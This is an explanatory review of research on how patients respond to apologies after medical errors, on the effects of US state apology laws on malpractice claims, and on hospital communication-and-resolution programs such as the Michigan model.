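The best reply depended on what the patient had just said. When she asked what had happened, laypeople preferred residents who accepted responsibility, such as one who said, "It's absolutely my fault for not following up on that". When she later said she had lost trust, apologizing made little difference to the ratings, but empathy and an offer to rebuild the relationship raised them.

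The residents who expressed their own feelings received higher ratings in the first two situations, which seems to conflict with Shannon and colleagues' advice. But only four residents did so in the first situation and five in the second, so a few good speakers could explain the result. A brief expression of remorse may also come across differently from an account of a sleepless night.

These ratings cannot prove that particular words made the difference, because the laypeople heard recordings, and a resident who readily admits a mistake may also sound warmer or more confident. The laypeople were also judging a conversation about someone else's care, although earlier research found that laypeople's ratings were consistent with those of patients harmed by medical care. They rated how well the residents communicated, not whether they would trust them.

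### Full, partial and absent apologies

Ninety percent of the residents apologized at least once, but only 65 percent admitted that there had been an error, so some apologized to the patient without admitting one. In *Apologies and Legal Settlement*, Robbennolt (2003) tested how people respond to such apologies in a dispute outside medicine. Until then, according to *Apology Within a Moral Dialectic*, scholars who wanted to loosen the rules on using apologies as evidence had relied mostly on anecdotes.

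Robbennolt asked 145 university employees to imagine that a neighbor had hit them with a bicycle while riding fast and reaching for a water bottle. The collision broke the participant's arm, which needed surgery, and the neighbor offered to cover the participant's out-of-pocket costs. Each participant read one of seven versions, which differed only in the apology and in what a lawyer told them about whether a court could hear it.

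In one version, the neighbor did not apologize. In the versions with a partial apology, the neighbor said, "I am so sorry that you were hurt", and wished them a quick recovery. In those with a full apology, the neighbor also said, "The accident was all my fault", and admitted going too fast without watching the road. The main comparison used the three versions that did not mention the law. The ratings in the lower half of the table run from 1 to 5:

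| | No apology | Partial apology | Full apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would accept the offer | 52% | 35% | 73% |
| Would reject it | 43% | 25% | about 14% |
| Unsure | 5% | 40% | about 14% |
| The neighbor feels regret | 2.86 | 2.63 | 4.14 |
| The neighbor will be careful in future | 3.50 | 3.30 | 4.18 |
| The offer makes up for the injury | 2.52 | 2.35 | 3.55 |

With a full apology, people thought better of the neighbor and the offer, although the money was the same. These opinions partly explained why more of them would settle. A partial apology mainly made people unsure. Fewer would accept the offer than with no apology, but fewer would reject it too. A partial apology also did not improve the ratings compared with no apology.

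Each of these three groups had only about 20 people. Compared with no apology, a full apology raised the odds that people would accept the offer rather than reject it, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In a second experiment, with 361 people, the type of apology had no significant effect on whether they would settle, though a full apology again improved their opinion of the neighbor. The experiments therefore give stronger support to the claim that admitting fault improves how people see the person who hurt them than to the claim that it leads them to settle.

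The second experiment also helps explain when a partial apology does harm. Robbennolt varied how clearly the cyclist was at fault and how serious the injury was. When the fault was clear, people who received a partial apology had less sympathy for the cyclist than people who received no apology, and they thought the cyclist was less likely to be careful in future. When the injury was severe, a partial apology led people to hold the cyclist more responsible and to consider the same offer less adequate.

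One explanation is that sympathy alone draws attention to the missing admission of fault. Robbennolt quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Cohen, who argued that it is insulting to express only sympathy "when you should be admitting your fault". An injured person may also doubt that someone who will not admit an obvious mistake has learned from it. Many people who sue say they want to prevent a repeat, so this doubt could affect whether they settle.

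A partial apology worked better when the fault was less clear or the injury was minor. People then considered it more adequate than no apology, but less adequate than a full one. If this carries over to medicine, sympathy alone would be a poor response to the insulin overdose, where the patient needed intensive care and the order sheet shows what went wrong. It would be more suitable for the stroke during angiography, which involved no error.

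Earlier research was more encouraging about partial apologies. In a study Robbennolt describes, Scher and Darley found that remorse, an admission of responsibility, a promise not to repeat the act and an offer of repair each improved people's judgments. Giving any apology at all improved them most. But these judgments did not concern a legal dispute, where the injured person may suspect that the other party is choosing words to avoid liability.

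Robbennolt found that legally protecting an apology from being used in court made no significant difference to how sincere participants thought it was or whether they would settle. Participants did think an unprotected apology was less likely to be an attempt to avoid a lawsuit. Robbennolt cautioned that people might be more skeptical of a protected apology from a corporation than from a neighbor, and a hospital is more like a corporation in this respect.

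In a later study, Robbennolt surveyed more than 550 people about a hypothetical injury, and apologies generally reduced the amount of money they asked for, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. Jurors may react differently from the injured person. Robbennolt's 2003 article describes two experiments by Bornstein and colleagues on a simulated malpractice case. In one, mock jurors awarded more compensation when the physician had expressed remorse both at the time of the injury and at trial.

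### What people say they would do

The University of Washington's *Doctors should consider providing more information to patients about medical errors* (2003) describes focus groups in which patients said they expected honesty to strengthen their trust. But they were predicting their own reactions and could be wrong. A patient who learns of a serious error may respect the doctor's honesty and still lose confidence in the doctor's skill.

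In the same survey of health plan members, Mazor and colleagues used eight versions of the questionnaire to test people's reactions to disclosure. The versions varied the error, the harm it caused and how fully the physician disclosed it. They concluded that patients would probably respond more favorably to a physician who disclosed everything, but that the details of the case and the severity of the harm also mattered. In some circumstances, full disclosure might not reduce people's desire for legal advice.

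The researchers controlled what the physician disclosed, so this design can show whether disclosure changed people's answers. But it measured how people expected to react to an imaginary physician, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not tell whether these answers predicted real behavior.

Wu and colleagues used videos instead. According to the medical blog KevinMD (2009), 200 adults watched actors play doctors responding to errors such as a tenfold overdose of chemotherapy. The doctors gave a full apology, a partial one or none. Viewers rated the doctors who apologized much more highly and were more willing to refer other patients to them, but they were no less likely to say they would sue. Referring someone to a doctor implies some trust, so the greater willingness to refer is indirect evidence that apologies help preserve trust. As in Mazor's survey, the design can support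 conclusions about what caused the viewers' opinions, but none of the viewers had suffered the harm.

Robbennolt cites a 1994 survey of patients and relatives taking legal action over medical care, in which 37 percent said they would not have sued if they had received a full explanation and an apology. This could be consistent with Wu's result, since an apology with an explanation might satisfy people who would sue mainly to find out what happened, but make no difference to those who need money for lasting injuries. Those respondents were also looking back on a dispute, and may have underestimated how much other motives mattered.

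### What happens to patients after real errors

Researchers cannot ethically tell some harmed patients the truth and keep it from others, so studies of real errors compare patients whose clinicians were more open with those whose clinicians were less open. These groups may also differ in other ways.

López and colleagues studied a random sample of adults treated in hospital. According to PSNet's *Disclosure of hospital adverse events and its association with patients' ratings* (2014), staff disclosed only 40 percent of the adverse events, and patients who were told tended to rate the quality of their care more highly. Quality ratings do not directly measure trust, and disclosure may not have caused the higher ratings. Staff were less likely to disclose preventable events, so the patients they told may have had less to complain about. Hospitals that are open about harm may also give better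 care in other respects.

Prentice, Bell and colleagues, in *Association of open communication and the emotional and behavioural impact*, looked at what happens years after a medical error. They surveyed 253 people in Massachusetts who reported an error and asked six questions about how openly health care providers had communicated afterward. Thirty-four percent reported no communication, and 24 percent reported at least five elements of open communication.

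Among people who had experienced a medical error three to six years earlier, 51 percent still had at least one emotional effect, such as sadness or anger. Fifty-seven percent avoided the doctors or facilities involved, and 67 percent reported a loss of trust.

After the researchers accounted for the severity of the error, people who reported the most open communication had about one-sixth the odds of lasting sadness or depression, and one-tenth the odds of still feeling abandoned or betrayed, compared with people who reported none. The estimates are imprecise because the sample was small. For sadness, the plausible range runs from one-twentieth to three-fifths of the odds, though even three-fifths would be a substantial difference.

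Open communication was also associated with greater willingness to return to the same doctors. In a press release, Brigham and Women's Hospital reported that 77 to 80 percent of people who received no communication avoided the doctors and facilities involved, compared with 30 percent or less of those whose providers had talked openly. But Prentice and colleagues found no association between open communication and either trust in health care or avoiding medical care altogether.

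Openness may repair a patient's relationship with particular clinicians without restoring confidence in the health system. Someone might go back to a surgeon who admitted a mistake and still worry that other doctors are hiding theirs. Or openness may increase general trust, but by too little for a survey of 253 people to detect.

The survey cannot establish that openness caused the better outcomes. Doctors may find it easier to be frank with patients they already get along with, and those patients may be more willing to return anyway. People who have recovered emotionally may also remember the conversations more kindly. Accounting for the severity of the error does not remove either problem.

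The Irish study gives the most direct accounts of how trust survives or breaks down. The researchers interviewed six patients and family members, five health care workers and five patient advocates. One mother described a minor incident involving her daughter, after which a staff member immediately accepted responsibility. She said, "I completely trusted him", and later took her daughter back to him. A patient in one of the studies that Sattar and colleagues reviewed similarly said she trusted her primary care doctor because the doctor had taken responsibility and shown remorse without becoming defensive.

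Another woman in Ireland had several missed diagnoses and then fought for a long time to get an apology, which she felt she had to pursue by legal means. The apology was a relief, but she still does not trust the health system and asks for all her records whenever she has a test. Her harm was more serious than the daughter's and her apology came much later, so either difference could explain why she lost trust and the mother did not.

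Some attempts at disclosure made matters worse. Staff promised one patient information about her case and then withheld it, which she said increased her mistrust and delayed her recovery from the trauma. A nurse described a meeting held before staff had all the evidence, where the clinicians became defensive and the family concluded that the clinicians were hiding the truth. Patients therefore need to hear about harm early, but staff need to agree first on what they know and what they are still trying to find out.

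Advocates added that staff often avoid the term "open disclosure" and invite families to a "debrief" or a "family meeting" instead. Some families left without knowing whether the hospital had formally disclosed anything. When one advocate asked a consultant whether a meeting was an open disclosure meeting, he replied that all his meetings were.

Patients who worked in health care could feel especially betrayed. One said she was hurt because she had thought she was special, as "one of them". Others found their training helped because they knew what good care should look like and how to pursue a complaint.

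These accounts cover trust, emotional recovery and returning for care, but they cannot show how common these experiences are or prove what caused them. All six patients and family members were women, and the researchers found participants through advocates and disclosure leads in the health system. The interviews ended in January 2024, eight months before Ireland's disclosure law took effect, so the accounts describe disclosure under a voluntary policy.

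## State apology laws: what they protect and what they changed

What a doctor tells a patient after an error can become evidence in a malpractice trial. *A Physician's Apology* (Zisk, 2015) describes a Utah physician who recommended replacing a joint in a patient's toe before trying more conservative treatment. The surgery failed, and after several more operations the patient was permanently disabled. The physician told the patient, "I jumped the gun", and "I don't think we should have done this surgery". The trial judge kept these statements from the jury, but an appeals court reversed that decision because they showed how a medical expert judged his own actions.

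The Utah court said an admission like this would not prove negligence by itself. But a District of Columbia court decided that a physician's admission of having performed the "wrong operation" was enough to establish an initial case of negligence, which the defense would then have to answer. Defense lawyers have therefore advised doctors to admit nothing.

An apology law changes the rules of evidence so that a patient cannot use certain statements to prove fault. The patient can still sue, and other evidence remains admissible. If the woman with diabetes sued over the insulin overdose, her lawyer could still show the jury the order sheet and question the nurses.

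### Sympathy-only and full apology laws

Massachusetts passed the first apology law in 1986, and it covered civil cases of any kind. A former state senator whose daughter had died in a traffic accident urged the state to pass it after learning that the driver had wanted to apologize but feared that the apology would count against him in a lawsuit.

Other states began to follow in 1999, and most of them wrote laws specifically for health care. *Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011), an economic study of the laws' effects, counted 36 states with apology laws by January 2009. *The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice* (2021), a review in a psychiatry journal, counted 39 states and the District of Columbia as of October 2020. Other lists differ slightly. ACEP Now's *"I'm Sorry" Laws by State*, written for emergency physicians, names 12 states without a law, including Illinois, which the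 2020 count lists as having one. Senators Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama proposed a federal version in 2005, but it never passed.

A sympathy-only law protects expressions of regret or condolence. The 2021 review cites North Dakota's statute, which covers conduct by a health care provider that expresses "apology, sympathy, commiseration, condolence, compassion, or benevolence". A full apology law also protects admissions of fault. Arizona's list of protected expressions includes "responsibility" and "liability". The review counted nine states with full apology laws, and the great majority of the others protected only sympathy.

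Suppose the physician in the insulin case says, "I'm so sorry you had such a frightening night. We gave you far too much insulin, and that was our mistake." Both kinds of law would keep the first sentence out of a trial. A full apology law would also exclude the second, but under a sympathy-only law the patient's lawyer could use it as evidence, so the physician would take a legal risk by telling the patient why she had become ill.

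Utah's statute protects apologies and expressions of sympathy, as well as descriptions of the sequence of events and their significance. A Utah physician could therefore explain how a nurse misread an order without creating evidence, but might not be able to add safely that the mistake was the physician's own fault. Fields, Mello and Kachalia (2020) note in *Apology laws and malpractice liability* that only a minority of states protect explanations and admissions of fault.

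### The dispute over the word "apology"

Some statutes protect an "apology" without saying whether that includes an admission of fault. The Ohio Supreme Court considered this question in *Stewart v. Vivian* (2017). Michelle Stewart died by suicide while in hospital for psychiatric treatment, and her husband, Dennis, sued her psychiatrist, Rodney Vivian. Dennis alleged that Vivian had told him it was a terrible situation, but that Michelle had said she wanted to kill herself. The remark could have hurt Vivian's defense because it suggested that he knew of the danger.

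Vivian testified that he had said in the conversation that he was "sorry this has happened", but the husband did not recall any apology or expression of sympathy. The court ruled for Vivian. Courts had previously read the Ohio statute as protecting only sympathy, but this court concluded that an apology, in the usual meaning of the word, can include an admission of fault. Ohio therefore became a full apology state, although the statute had not changed.

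Utah's Court of Appeals reached the opposite conclusion three years earlier. According to Zisk, the court found that it could not settle the matter with dictionaries, because an apology may or may not admit fault. It held that admissions of fault were admissible because the Utah statute did not explicitly protect them.

North Dakota's statute also contains the word "apology". If its courts followed Ohio's reasoning, the statute would protect admissions of fault, even though reviewers class it as sympathy-only. This ambiguity helps explain why two legal reviews cited by Ho and Liu, published within about a year of each other, counted eight and five full apology laws. Doctors are even less likely than legal reviewers to know how a court will read a statute, and Zisk reports that many clinicians still hesitate to discuss mistakes openly because of this uncertainty.

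### Why legislators expected fewer lawsuits

Lawmakers' stated aim was "to reduce lawsuits and encourage settlements" (quoted in McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019, *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*). They reasoned that doctors fail to apologize for fear of creating evidence, and that legal protection would free them to do so. They expected apologies to calm patients and make them less likely to sue.

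There is good evidence that people hold back apologies for fear that they will be used in court. In a survey of hospital risk managers that Ho and Liu cite, 92 percent responded to mistakes with an explanation, but only 68 percent would include an apology and 33 percent would accept responsibility. The percentages fall as the statements become more legally risky. But an apology law doesn't address other reasons for silence, such as shame and lack of training.

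Legal protection can free doctors to apologize only if they know about it, trust it, and find that it covers what they need to say. Most American apology laws do not protect admissions of fault, which doctors have most reason to fear making. Doctors may also worry about their insurance. *Why do apology laws fail* (Varela, 2021) notes that insurers regularly told clients an apology would void their coverage. Apology laws in the Canadian provinces prevent an apology from voiding coverage and also protect admissions of fault.

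The evidence that apologies calm people, including Robbennolt's experiments, is stronger for full apologies than for sympathy alone. Laws that protect only sympathy therefore encourage the less effective kind of apology.

Patients who are no longer angry may still sue. Injured people often name anger as a reason for suing, but some also need money for further treatment or lost income. Van Horn told Claims Journal (2019) that "people sue for money" and that saying sorry is not enough. This is consistent with the video study by Wu and colleagues, in which apologies did not make viewers less likely to say they would sue.

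### The information effect

An apology can also alert a patient to an error. McMichael explains that a patient who learns of an error this way cannot use the apology in court but can look for other evidence (quoted in Vanderbilt University, 2017). The woman with diabetes would have no reason to ask for her order sheet until someone apologized for the overdose. By revealing errors, apologies could increase the number of claims even if every apology made patients less angry.

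A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Let *N* be the number of patients injured by errors, *k* the share who learn of the error, and *c* the share of those patients who make a claim. If patients who do not know of an error never claim, the number of claims is:

*N* × *k* × *c*

The figures below are invented for illustration. They start with 1,000 injured patients. Thirty percent learn of the error, and 10 percent of those patients make a claim.

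| Situation | Patients who learn of the error | Share of them who claim | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| All are told, and just as many of those who know claim | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| All are told, and the claiming rate halves | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| All are told, and claims stay level | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |
| 400 are told, and claims stay level | 400 | 7.5% | 30 |

If hospitals told every patient, claims would stay at 30 only if the claiming rate fell from 10 percent to 3 percent. If the rate fell by half, there would still be 20 more claims. The last row is more realistic for an apology law, which might persuade some more doctors to speak but would not result in every patient being told. In that case, the claiming rate would still have to fall by a quarter to keep claims at 30.

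The calculation probably overstates the danger. Some patients make claims because nobody will explain what happened, and openness could prevent those claims, including ones where no error occurred. Severe injuries are also harder to overlook, so the newly informed patients may have milder ones and less reason to claim. The net effect depends on how many patients already know, how many more a law causes doctors to tell, and how those patients react.

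An apology that expresses sympathy without admitting fault may also alert patients to possible malpractice. The 2021 review describes a hypothetical patient who develops sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, during a ten-year relationship with a primary care doctor. The patient would probably not suspect malpractice, but a vague apology from the doctor might raise that suspicion without resolving it. A sympathy-only law gives the doctor a legal reason to say nothing further, and the patient might then hire a lawyer to find out more.

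### Ho and Liu's evidence that the laws worked

Ho and Liu studied the laws' effects using 225,319 payments from the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database of malpractice payments made on behalf of doctors and other health practitioners. They compared changes in payments in states that passed apology laws with changes over the same years in states without them. This controls for lasting differences between states and for trends that affected the whole country.

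After states passed apology laws, paid claims rose by 14 to 15 percent and total compensation by 20 to 27 percent. Ho and Liu argued that these increases mostly reflected earlier settlements. The database includes a case only after someone has paid, and cases took almost four years on average to resolve. If an apology law led patients to settle sooner, more cases would appear in the database by 2009 even if no more patients had filed claims.

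To check this, they looked at the four states that had passed laws before 2002. If more patients were suing, the increase should have appeared among older incidents as well as recent ones. Instead, the estimated effect was close to zero for the oldest incidents and grew as more recent ones entered the sample. Paid claims for insignificant injuries, which usually settle quickly, fell by about 17 to 18 percent.

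The clearest benefits appeared in cases of major permanent injury or death. Among cases resolved by 2009, those in states with an apology law settled 19 to 20 percent faster. Payments were about 14 to 17 percent lower, or roughly $55,000 to $73,000 less per case. These results fit legislators' hope that apologies would help people settle.

In a second study, *What's an Apology Worth?* (2011), Ho and Liu estimated that the laws reduced the average payment by $32,342, or 12.8 percent. The largest reductions were about $125,000 in cases involving childbirth and about $115,000 in cases involving patients under a year old. Ho and Liu had expected apologies to matter more in fields such as obstetrics, where doctors depend on their reputations and patients are uncertain about the quality of care. But the study used the same database and basic method as the first, so it does not independently confirm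 its results.

The database leaves out claims that end without a payment, so a fall in paid claims could mean that fewer patients claimed, or that just as many claimed but more got nothing. Unpaid claims still cost money to defend and can distress both doctors and patients. The database also misses payments made in a hospital's name instead of a doctor's. An earlier comparison with other records suggested that it missed about 20 percent of cases this way, although the missing cases resembled the recorded ones.

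### McMichael's evidence that the laws backfired

McMichael and colleagues filled part of this gap with confidential records from a large national malpractice insurer, which included claims that ended without payment. The records covered about 90 percent of American physicians in one specialty from 2004 to 2011. The researchers couldn't name the specialty because of the insurer's confidentiality rules, but some physicians in the specialty regularly performed surgery and others did not.

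Apology laws had no substantial effect on surgeons' probability of facing a claim or on their average payment. For nonsurgeons, the laws increased both the probability of a lawsuit and the average payment. A nonsurgeon's estimated chance of being sued under an apology law was almost one and a half times the national average. Advisory Board (2019), a health care research company, gives the increase as 46 percent but describes it as an increase in the chance that a claim would become a lawsuit.

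McMichael and colleagues attributed the difference to what patients already know. Someone who becomes ill after an operation can easily suspect the surgeon. But a patient who sees a doctor for years may have trouble connecting an illness with any particular decision, so an apology is more likely to reveal an error.

But the claims data do not fully fit this explanation. According to the 2021 review, the laws did not change nonsurgeons' likelihood of facing a claim, although more of them faced claims that led to litigation. If apologies were mainly alerting patients to errors they would never have discovered, total claims should have risen too. An increase in lawsuits alone suggests that some patients who would have claimed anyway became less willing to settle.

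Varela offers a possible explanation. When a patient can use an apology in court, apologizing is risky, so mainly doctors who value the relationship do it, and patients can take the risk as a sign of sincerity. Legal protection removes that risk, so doctors who only want to avoid a trial apologize too. Patients cannot tell them apart from the sincere ones, and some reject the apology and refuse to settle. Varela predicts this effect mainly in long doctor-patient relationships, where a sincere apology mattered most, which would explain why the laws affected nonsurgeons and left surgeons' cases unchanged.

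This theory has little direct support. Varela built a mathematical model and fitted it to results that McMichael and colleagues had already published. Robbennolt found that legal protection made no significant difference to how sincere an apology seemed, which counts against the theory, although people may be more suspicious of a doctor than of a neighbor.

The insurer's records include unpaid claims, which makes them better than Ho and Liu's database for studying whether patients sue. Ho and Liu's data cover many more practitioners and specialties. The lack of unpaid claims could explain why Ho and Liu missed an increase in lawsuits, but the two teams also disagree about payments. Ho and Liu found lower payments, while McMichael and colleagues found higher payments for nonsurgeons. The insurer's one specialty may differ from the rest of medicine, but nobody can check this while the specialty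 remains confidential.

### Heart attacks and insurance premiums

If apology laws made doctors less afraid of lawsuits, they should also practice less defensive medicine, meaning tests and treatments that mainly protect against future claims. In *The Failure of "Sorry"*, McMichael (2019) looked for this change in more than 1.6 million hospital stays for heart attacks between 1999 and 2011, about a quarter of all American heart attacks in those years. The records included each patient's treatment, other diagnoses, length of stay and costs.

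McMichael found no evidence that apology laws changed the types of treatment patients received. Caps on damages for pain and suffering, a more familiar way to limit malpractice lawsuits, did reduce intensive treatment in the same population. Patients stayed in hospital longer under apology laws, and McMichael found some evidence that their risk of death rose. He interpreted the longer stays as a sign of more defensive medicine, prompted by a greater risk of lawsuits.

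This evidence about apologies is indirect, because the data contain neither apologies nor claims and hospitals keep patients longer for many reasons. A rule about courtroom evidence also seems unlikely to make heart attacks more deadly, so the result for deaths may reflect some other difference between the states. The finding that treatment did not become less intensive is easier to accept, and it counts against the idea that the laws did much to reassure doctors.

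The main new evidence since 2020 concerns insurance. In *Insuring Apologies* (2021), McMichael examined 19 years of malpractice premiums for general surgery, internal medicine, and obstetrics and gynecology. Premiums were 10 to 16 percent higher under apology laws, or about $5,000 more a year for surgeons, $1,700 for internists and $7,200 for obstetricians. Insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk of claims, so premiums should reflect information that public databases lack.

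The higher premiums for surgeons are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that surgeons were unaffected, although the unnamed specialty may not have been general surgery. Ho and Liu had also looked at premiums in the same three fields from 1995 to 2005 and found almost no significant effects. They warned that premiums are heavily regulated and slow to change, so an increase may have appeared only later.

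McMichael wrote or co-wrote all three studies that found harmful effects, and Ho and Liu wrote both that found benefits, so the disagreement is between two research teams that used different data. Together, their results give legislators little reason to expect a sympathy-only law to reduce lawsuits. The results are weaker evidence that such laws generally increase lawsuits.

### Did doctors apologize more?

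None of these studies observed whether doctors apologized. Ho and Liu said they knew of no comprehensive set of malpractice cases that recorded apologies, and they assumed that doctors would apologize more once it became safer. The 2021 review reports this assumption as a finding that the laws increased apologies. McMichael's records of claims, hospital stays and premiums also do not show what doctors told patients.

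Both sides attribute their results to a change in what doctors say. If doctors kept talking to patients as before, the laws could not have calmed patients or alerted them to errors, and the results would need another explanation, such as some other change in the states that passed the laws.

Ho and Liu checked whether coincidence could explain their results. They accounted for other malpractice reforms, tested false dates three years before each state's law passed, and assigned imaginary laws to randomly chosen states. The false dates and imaginary laws produced no significant effects, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation for the effects of the real laws. But these checks cannot show that anyone apologized. To find that out, researchers would have to ask patients in the same states, before and after a law took effect, what their doctors had told them about harm.

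The studies also provide little evidence about full apology laws. McMichael and colleagues excluded states with these laws from the insurer study because there were too few. Ho and Liu found no significant difference between full and sympathy-only laws, but with so few full apology states they could easily have missed one. The 2021 review bases its argument that full apology laws would work better mainly on research into apologies, and acknowledges that much of the case is theoretical.

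The insurer's records and the hospital data both end in 2011. Federal rules completed in 2020 have since given patients full access to their electronic health records. A patient who can read the chart at home may learn of an error without an apology, which would weaken the information effect. An apology might then do more to calm the patient and less to inform them.

### Tort reform in disguise

Arbel and Kaplan (2016) argue in *Tort Reform through the Back Door* that apology laws are a form of tort reform, meaning legal changes that limit lawsuits over injuries or the compensation they bring. McMichael and colleagues quote them calling the laws "de-facto tort reform" and saying that tort reformers took over the language of ethicists and dispute-resolution experts. On this view, legislators and the public accepted a limit on lawsuits because it looked like a way to encourage decency.

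The purpose and scope of the laws support this charge. Lawmakers said they wanted fewer lawsuits, and most of the laws apply only to health care, a traditional target of tort reform. The history of the laws supports it less well. The Massachusetts law began with a bereaved father who wanted an apology, and Ho and Liu found that the party balance in state legislatures did not predict which states passed apology laws. The laws also did not tend to accompany other tort reforms. Ho and Liu say that people generally attribute the laws to pressure from activists, though the two had no hard data on this.

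Even when a doctor has good motives, a patient who takes a protected apology as a brave admission may not realize that the doctor risked nothing by making it. Varela cites a warning by the legal scholar Jonathan Cohen that sophisticated defendants could use the laws to take advantage of such patients, and a concern in a Canadian government paper that some would accept too little money. The smaller payments that Ho and Liu found may mean that apologies helped both sides reach fair settlements quickly, or that severely injured patients gave up money they needed. Researchers would have to compare the payments with the patients' losses to tell which.

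Zisk opposes any legal protection for apologies. Doctors already have an ethical duty to tell patients about mistakes, and Zisk argues that they should admit responsibility and answer for it in court like anyone else. An unprotected apology may also be more convincing, for the reason Varela gives. But doctors have had this duty for decades and have often failed to meet it.

McMichael and colleagues advise individual doctors not to apologize unless they do so as part of a specific apology and disclosure program. This may be sensible advice for avoiding lawsuits, but it would leave patients at many hospitals without an apology, and the study measured legal risk, not what doctors owe patients. McMichael and colleagues also stress that their findings do not contradict the lower costs reported by some hospital programs, which combine apologies with other measures.

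Doug Wojcieszak, founder of the advocacy and training group Sorry Works!, emphasized that distinction. He had called an early version of the insurer study a "hit job" on the disclosure movement. In Sorry Works!'s *Stanford Law Review Article*, his response to the final version, he accepted most of the results and said apology laws had always been a poor substitute for disclosure programs. In his view, the laws make doctors more comfortable about apologizing but have little legal value, since a defense lawyer should want the jury to hear how openly the hospital behaved. He objected to the suggestion that defense lawyers had been right to discourage apologies, because many had discouraged all communication after an injury, which makes families angry.

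Wojcieszak proposed that states protect a hospital's apologies only if it runs a formal disclosure program that meets set standards. Patients and families could bring a lawyer, and the hospital would need a system for promptly offering fair compensation when it owed any.

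## Communication-and-resolution programs: the procedure and how far hospitals follow it

Communication-and-resolution programs (CRPs), the formal programs that Wojcieszak wanted states to favor, combine an apology with an investigation, an explanation and, where care was at fault, compensation. Thomas Gallagher said in Relias Media's *When Handling Adverse Events, Experts Tout Benefits of Transparency* that an apology by itself "is not worth a lot" to patients and families. Sokol-Hessner, Adams and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm* that "reconciliation" may replace "resolution" in the name, because some harmed people never feel that anything has been resolved.

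### Michigan's three commitments

Richard Boothman, who designed the Michigan model, had spent 22 years as a trial lawyer defending doctors and hospitals. He told ENTtoday (2015) that the better he became, the more likely he was to "win a case I shouldn't win", which worked against his clients' long-term interest in safe care. He argued that Michigan had enough medical expertise to judge its own care without a courtroom. In 2001 he circulated three principles, which Boothman and colleagues set out as follows:

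- "Compensate patients quickly and fairly when unreasonable medical care caused injury."
- If the care was reasonable, or did not make the outcome worse, "support caregivers and the organization vigorously".
- "Reduce patient injuries (and therefore claims) by learning through patients' experiences."

The second principle broke with past practice as much as the first. Ann Arbor Observer's *The Honesty Policy* reports that hospitals that believed their staff were blameless might still settle if that was cheaper than going to court, and that Michigan had often done so before 2001. Boothman and colleagues argue that such payments demoralize staff and teach lawyers that suing carries no risk. One of the first cases to reach trial after the change involved the chair of a major department, who assumed that the health system would settle. The health system considered the claim groundless, so it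 went through a long trial and won. The chair then advocated the new approach to other senior physicians.

Boothman first worded the second principle as a promise to staff, without mentioning what the patient would hear. Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025) reword it in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* as a promise to give patients an honest and compassionate explanation even when the care was reasonable. They also call the third commitment, learning from harm, the most important.

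### The procedure, step by step

Under the Michigan model, the hospital first has to find out that it has harmed someone. In the insulin overdose case, the nurse who found the patient unresponsive could file an incident report, but Michigan does not rely on such reports alone. Staff may fear implicating themselves or a colleague, or may have reported problems before and seen nothing happen. Boothman and colleagues therefore recommend searching other records too, such as billing data that show bleeding after surgery or an unplanned return to hospital. A patient's complaint or a lawyer's letter can also reveal harm.

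Error reports at Michigan rose from 2,500 in 2008 to 36,000 less than a decade later, according to *Health Systems Turn to Communication and Resolution Programs to Identify Errors* (2017). Staff probably became more willing to report, since a fourteenfold increase in actual errors is hard to believe. The total does not show what share of harm the hospital still missed.

Next, staff have a first conversation with the patient, before anyone knows the full story. They would tell the woman with diabetes that her blood sugar had fallen dangerously low, that they did not yet know why, and when she would hear more. They would also ask what she remembered and what she needed. Michigan's risk managers, who are trained in mediation, have learned to share facts and avoid speculation. An admission is hard to take back, and a denial that proves wrong makes the patient doubt whatever the hospital tells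 her afterward.

Risk managers with clinical training then investigate. They would compare the order sheet with the dose the patient received and interview the physician and both nurses. Patients and relatives can also fill gaps in the record. In a Texas project funded by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), 62 interviews with patients and families produced important information that hospital investigators did not otherwise have.

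Investigators must determine whether the care was reasonable and, if it was not, whether it caused the injury. Under deny and defend, lawyers asked whether the hospital could win in court, which could depend on how well a witness would come across to a jury. Boothman and colleagues regard the quality of care as a clinical question that clinicians can answer best, if they are willing to be honest about their peers.

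Suppose the investigators establish that the nurse gave 70 units because the physician had written "7U", which looked like "70". Michigan would probably judge the care unreasonable, because the physician hadn't written the dose in the approved way. Staff would explain the mistake to the patient, apologize and offer compensation. The patient recovered after one night in intensive care, so the offer might cover her medical bills, lost earnings and distress. For a lasting injury, Michigan calls on economists, financial planners and experts in long-term care to estimate what the patient will need. It also considers what a court might award, because patients could see a much lower offer as an attempt to get rid of them cheaply.

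Boothman and colleagues consider an offer of compensation essential to an apology. They quote Lucian Leape, one of the researchers who studied injuries in New York: "Apology without compensation is like taking a shower in a raincoat."

Now suppose the records show that the nurse gave 7 units, which was the right dose, and that the staff monitored the patient properly. The patient's low blood sugar would then be a complication of reasonable care. The hospital would tell her what happened and how it reached its conclusion, and express sympathy, but it would not offer compensation. If she sued, it would defend the physician and nurses, at trial if necessary.

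The last step is to correct the cause. After the overdose, the hospital might stop accepting handwritten insulin orders. Boothman and colleagues argue that this work must start while the claim is still open, because a hospital that leaves a known danger in place exposes other patients to the same injury.

### When the investigation gets it wrong

Every step after the first conversation depends on an accurate investigation. Hickson and colleagues illustrate how difficult this is with an invented case, in which surgeons leave a sponge inside a 75-year-old man during an emergency bowel operation and a scan reveals it three days later. Risk managers interview the operating team, who explain that the operation was added late, that everyone was busy, and that they wrongly recorded the sponge count as correct. The hospital's leaders visit the patient, apologize, tell him he deserves compensation,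 and describe plans to retrain nurses and audit counts for six months.

The patient replies that the surgeon had already visited that morning and blamed incompetent nurses. The hospital had been about to retrain nurses, but its leaders look again and find that both members of the nursing team had more than five years' experience and good evaluations. The surgeon had caused the problem by interrupting their counts, making a nurse hold a phone to his ear while he closed the wound, and refusing a request to count again.

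The leaders go back to the patient, correct what the surgeon had told him and agree on a settlement. When they review old cases, they find the same surgeon in three of them. Staff had complained about him before, but the complaints had led to no action, and his department chair still defended him as skilled and productive.

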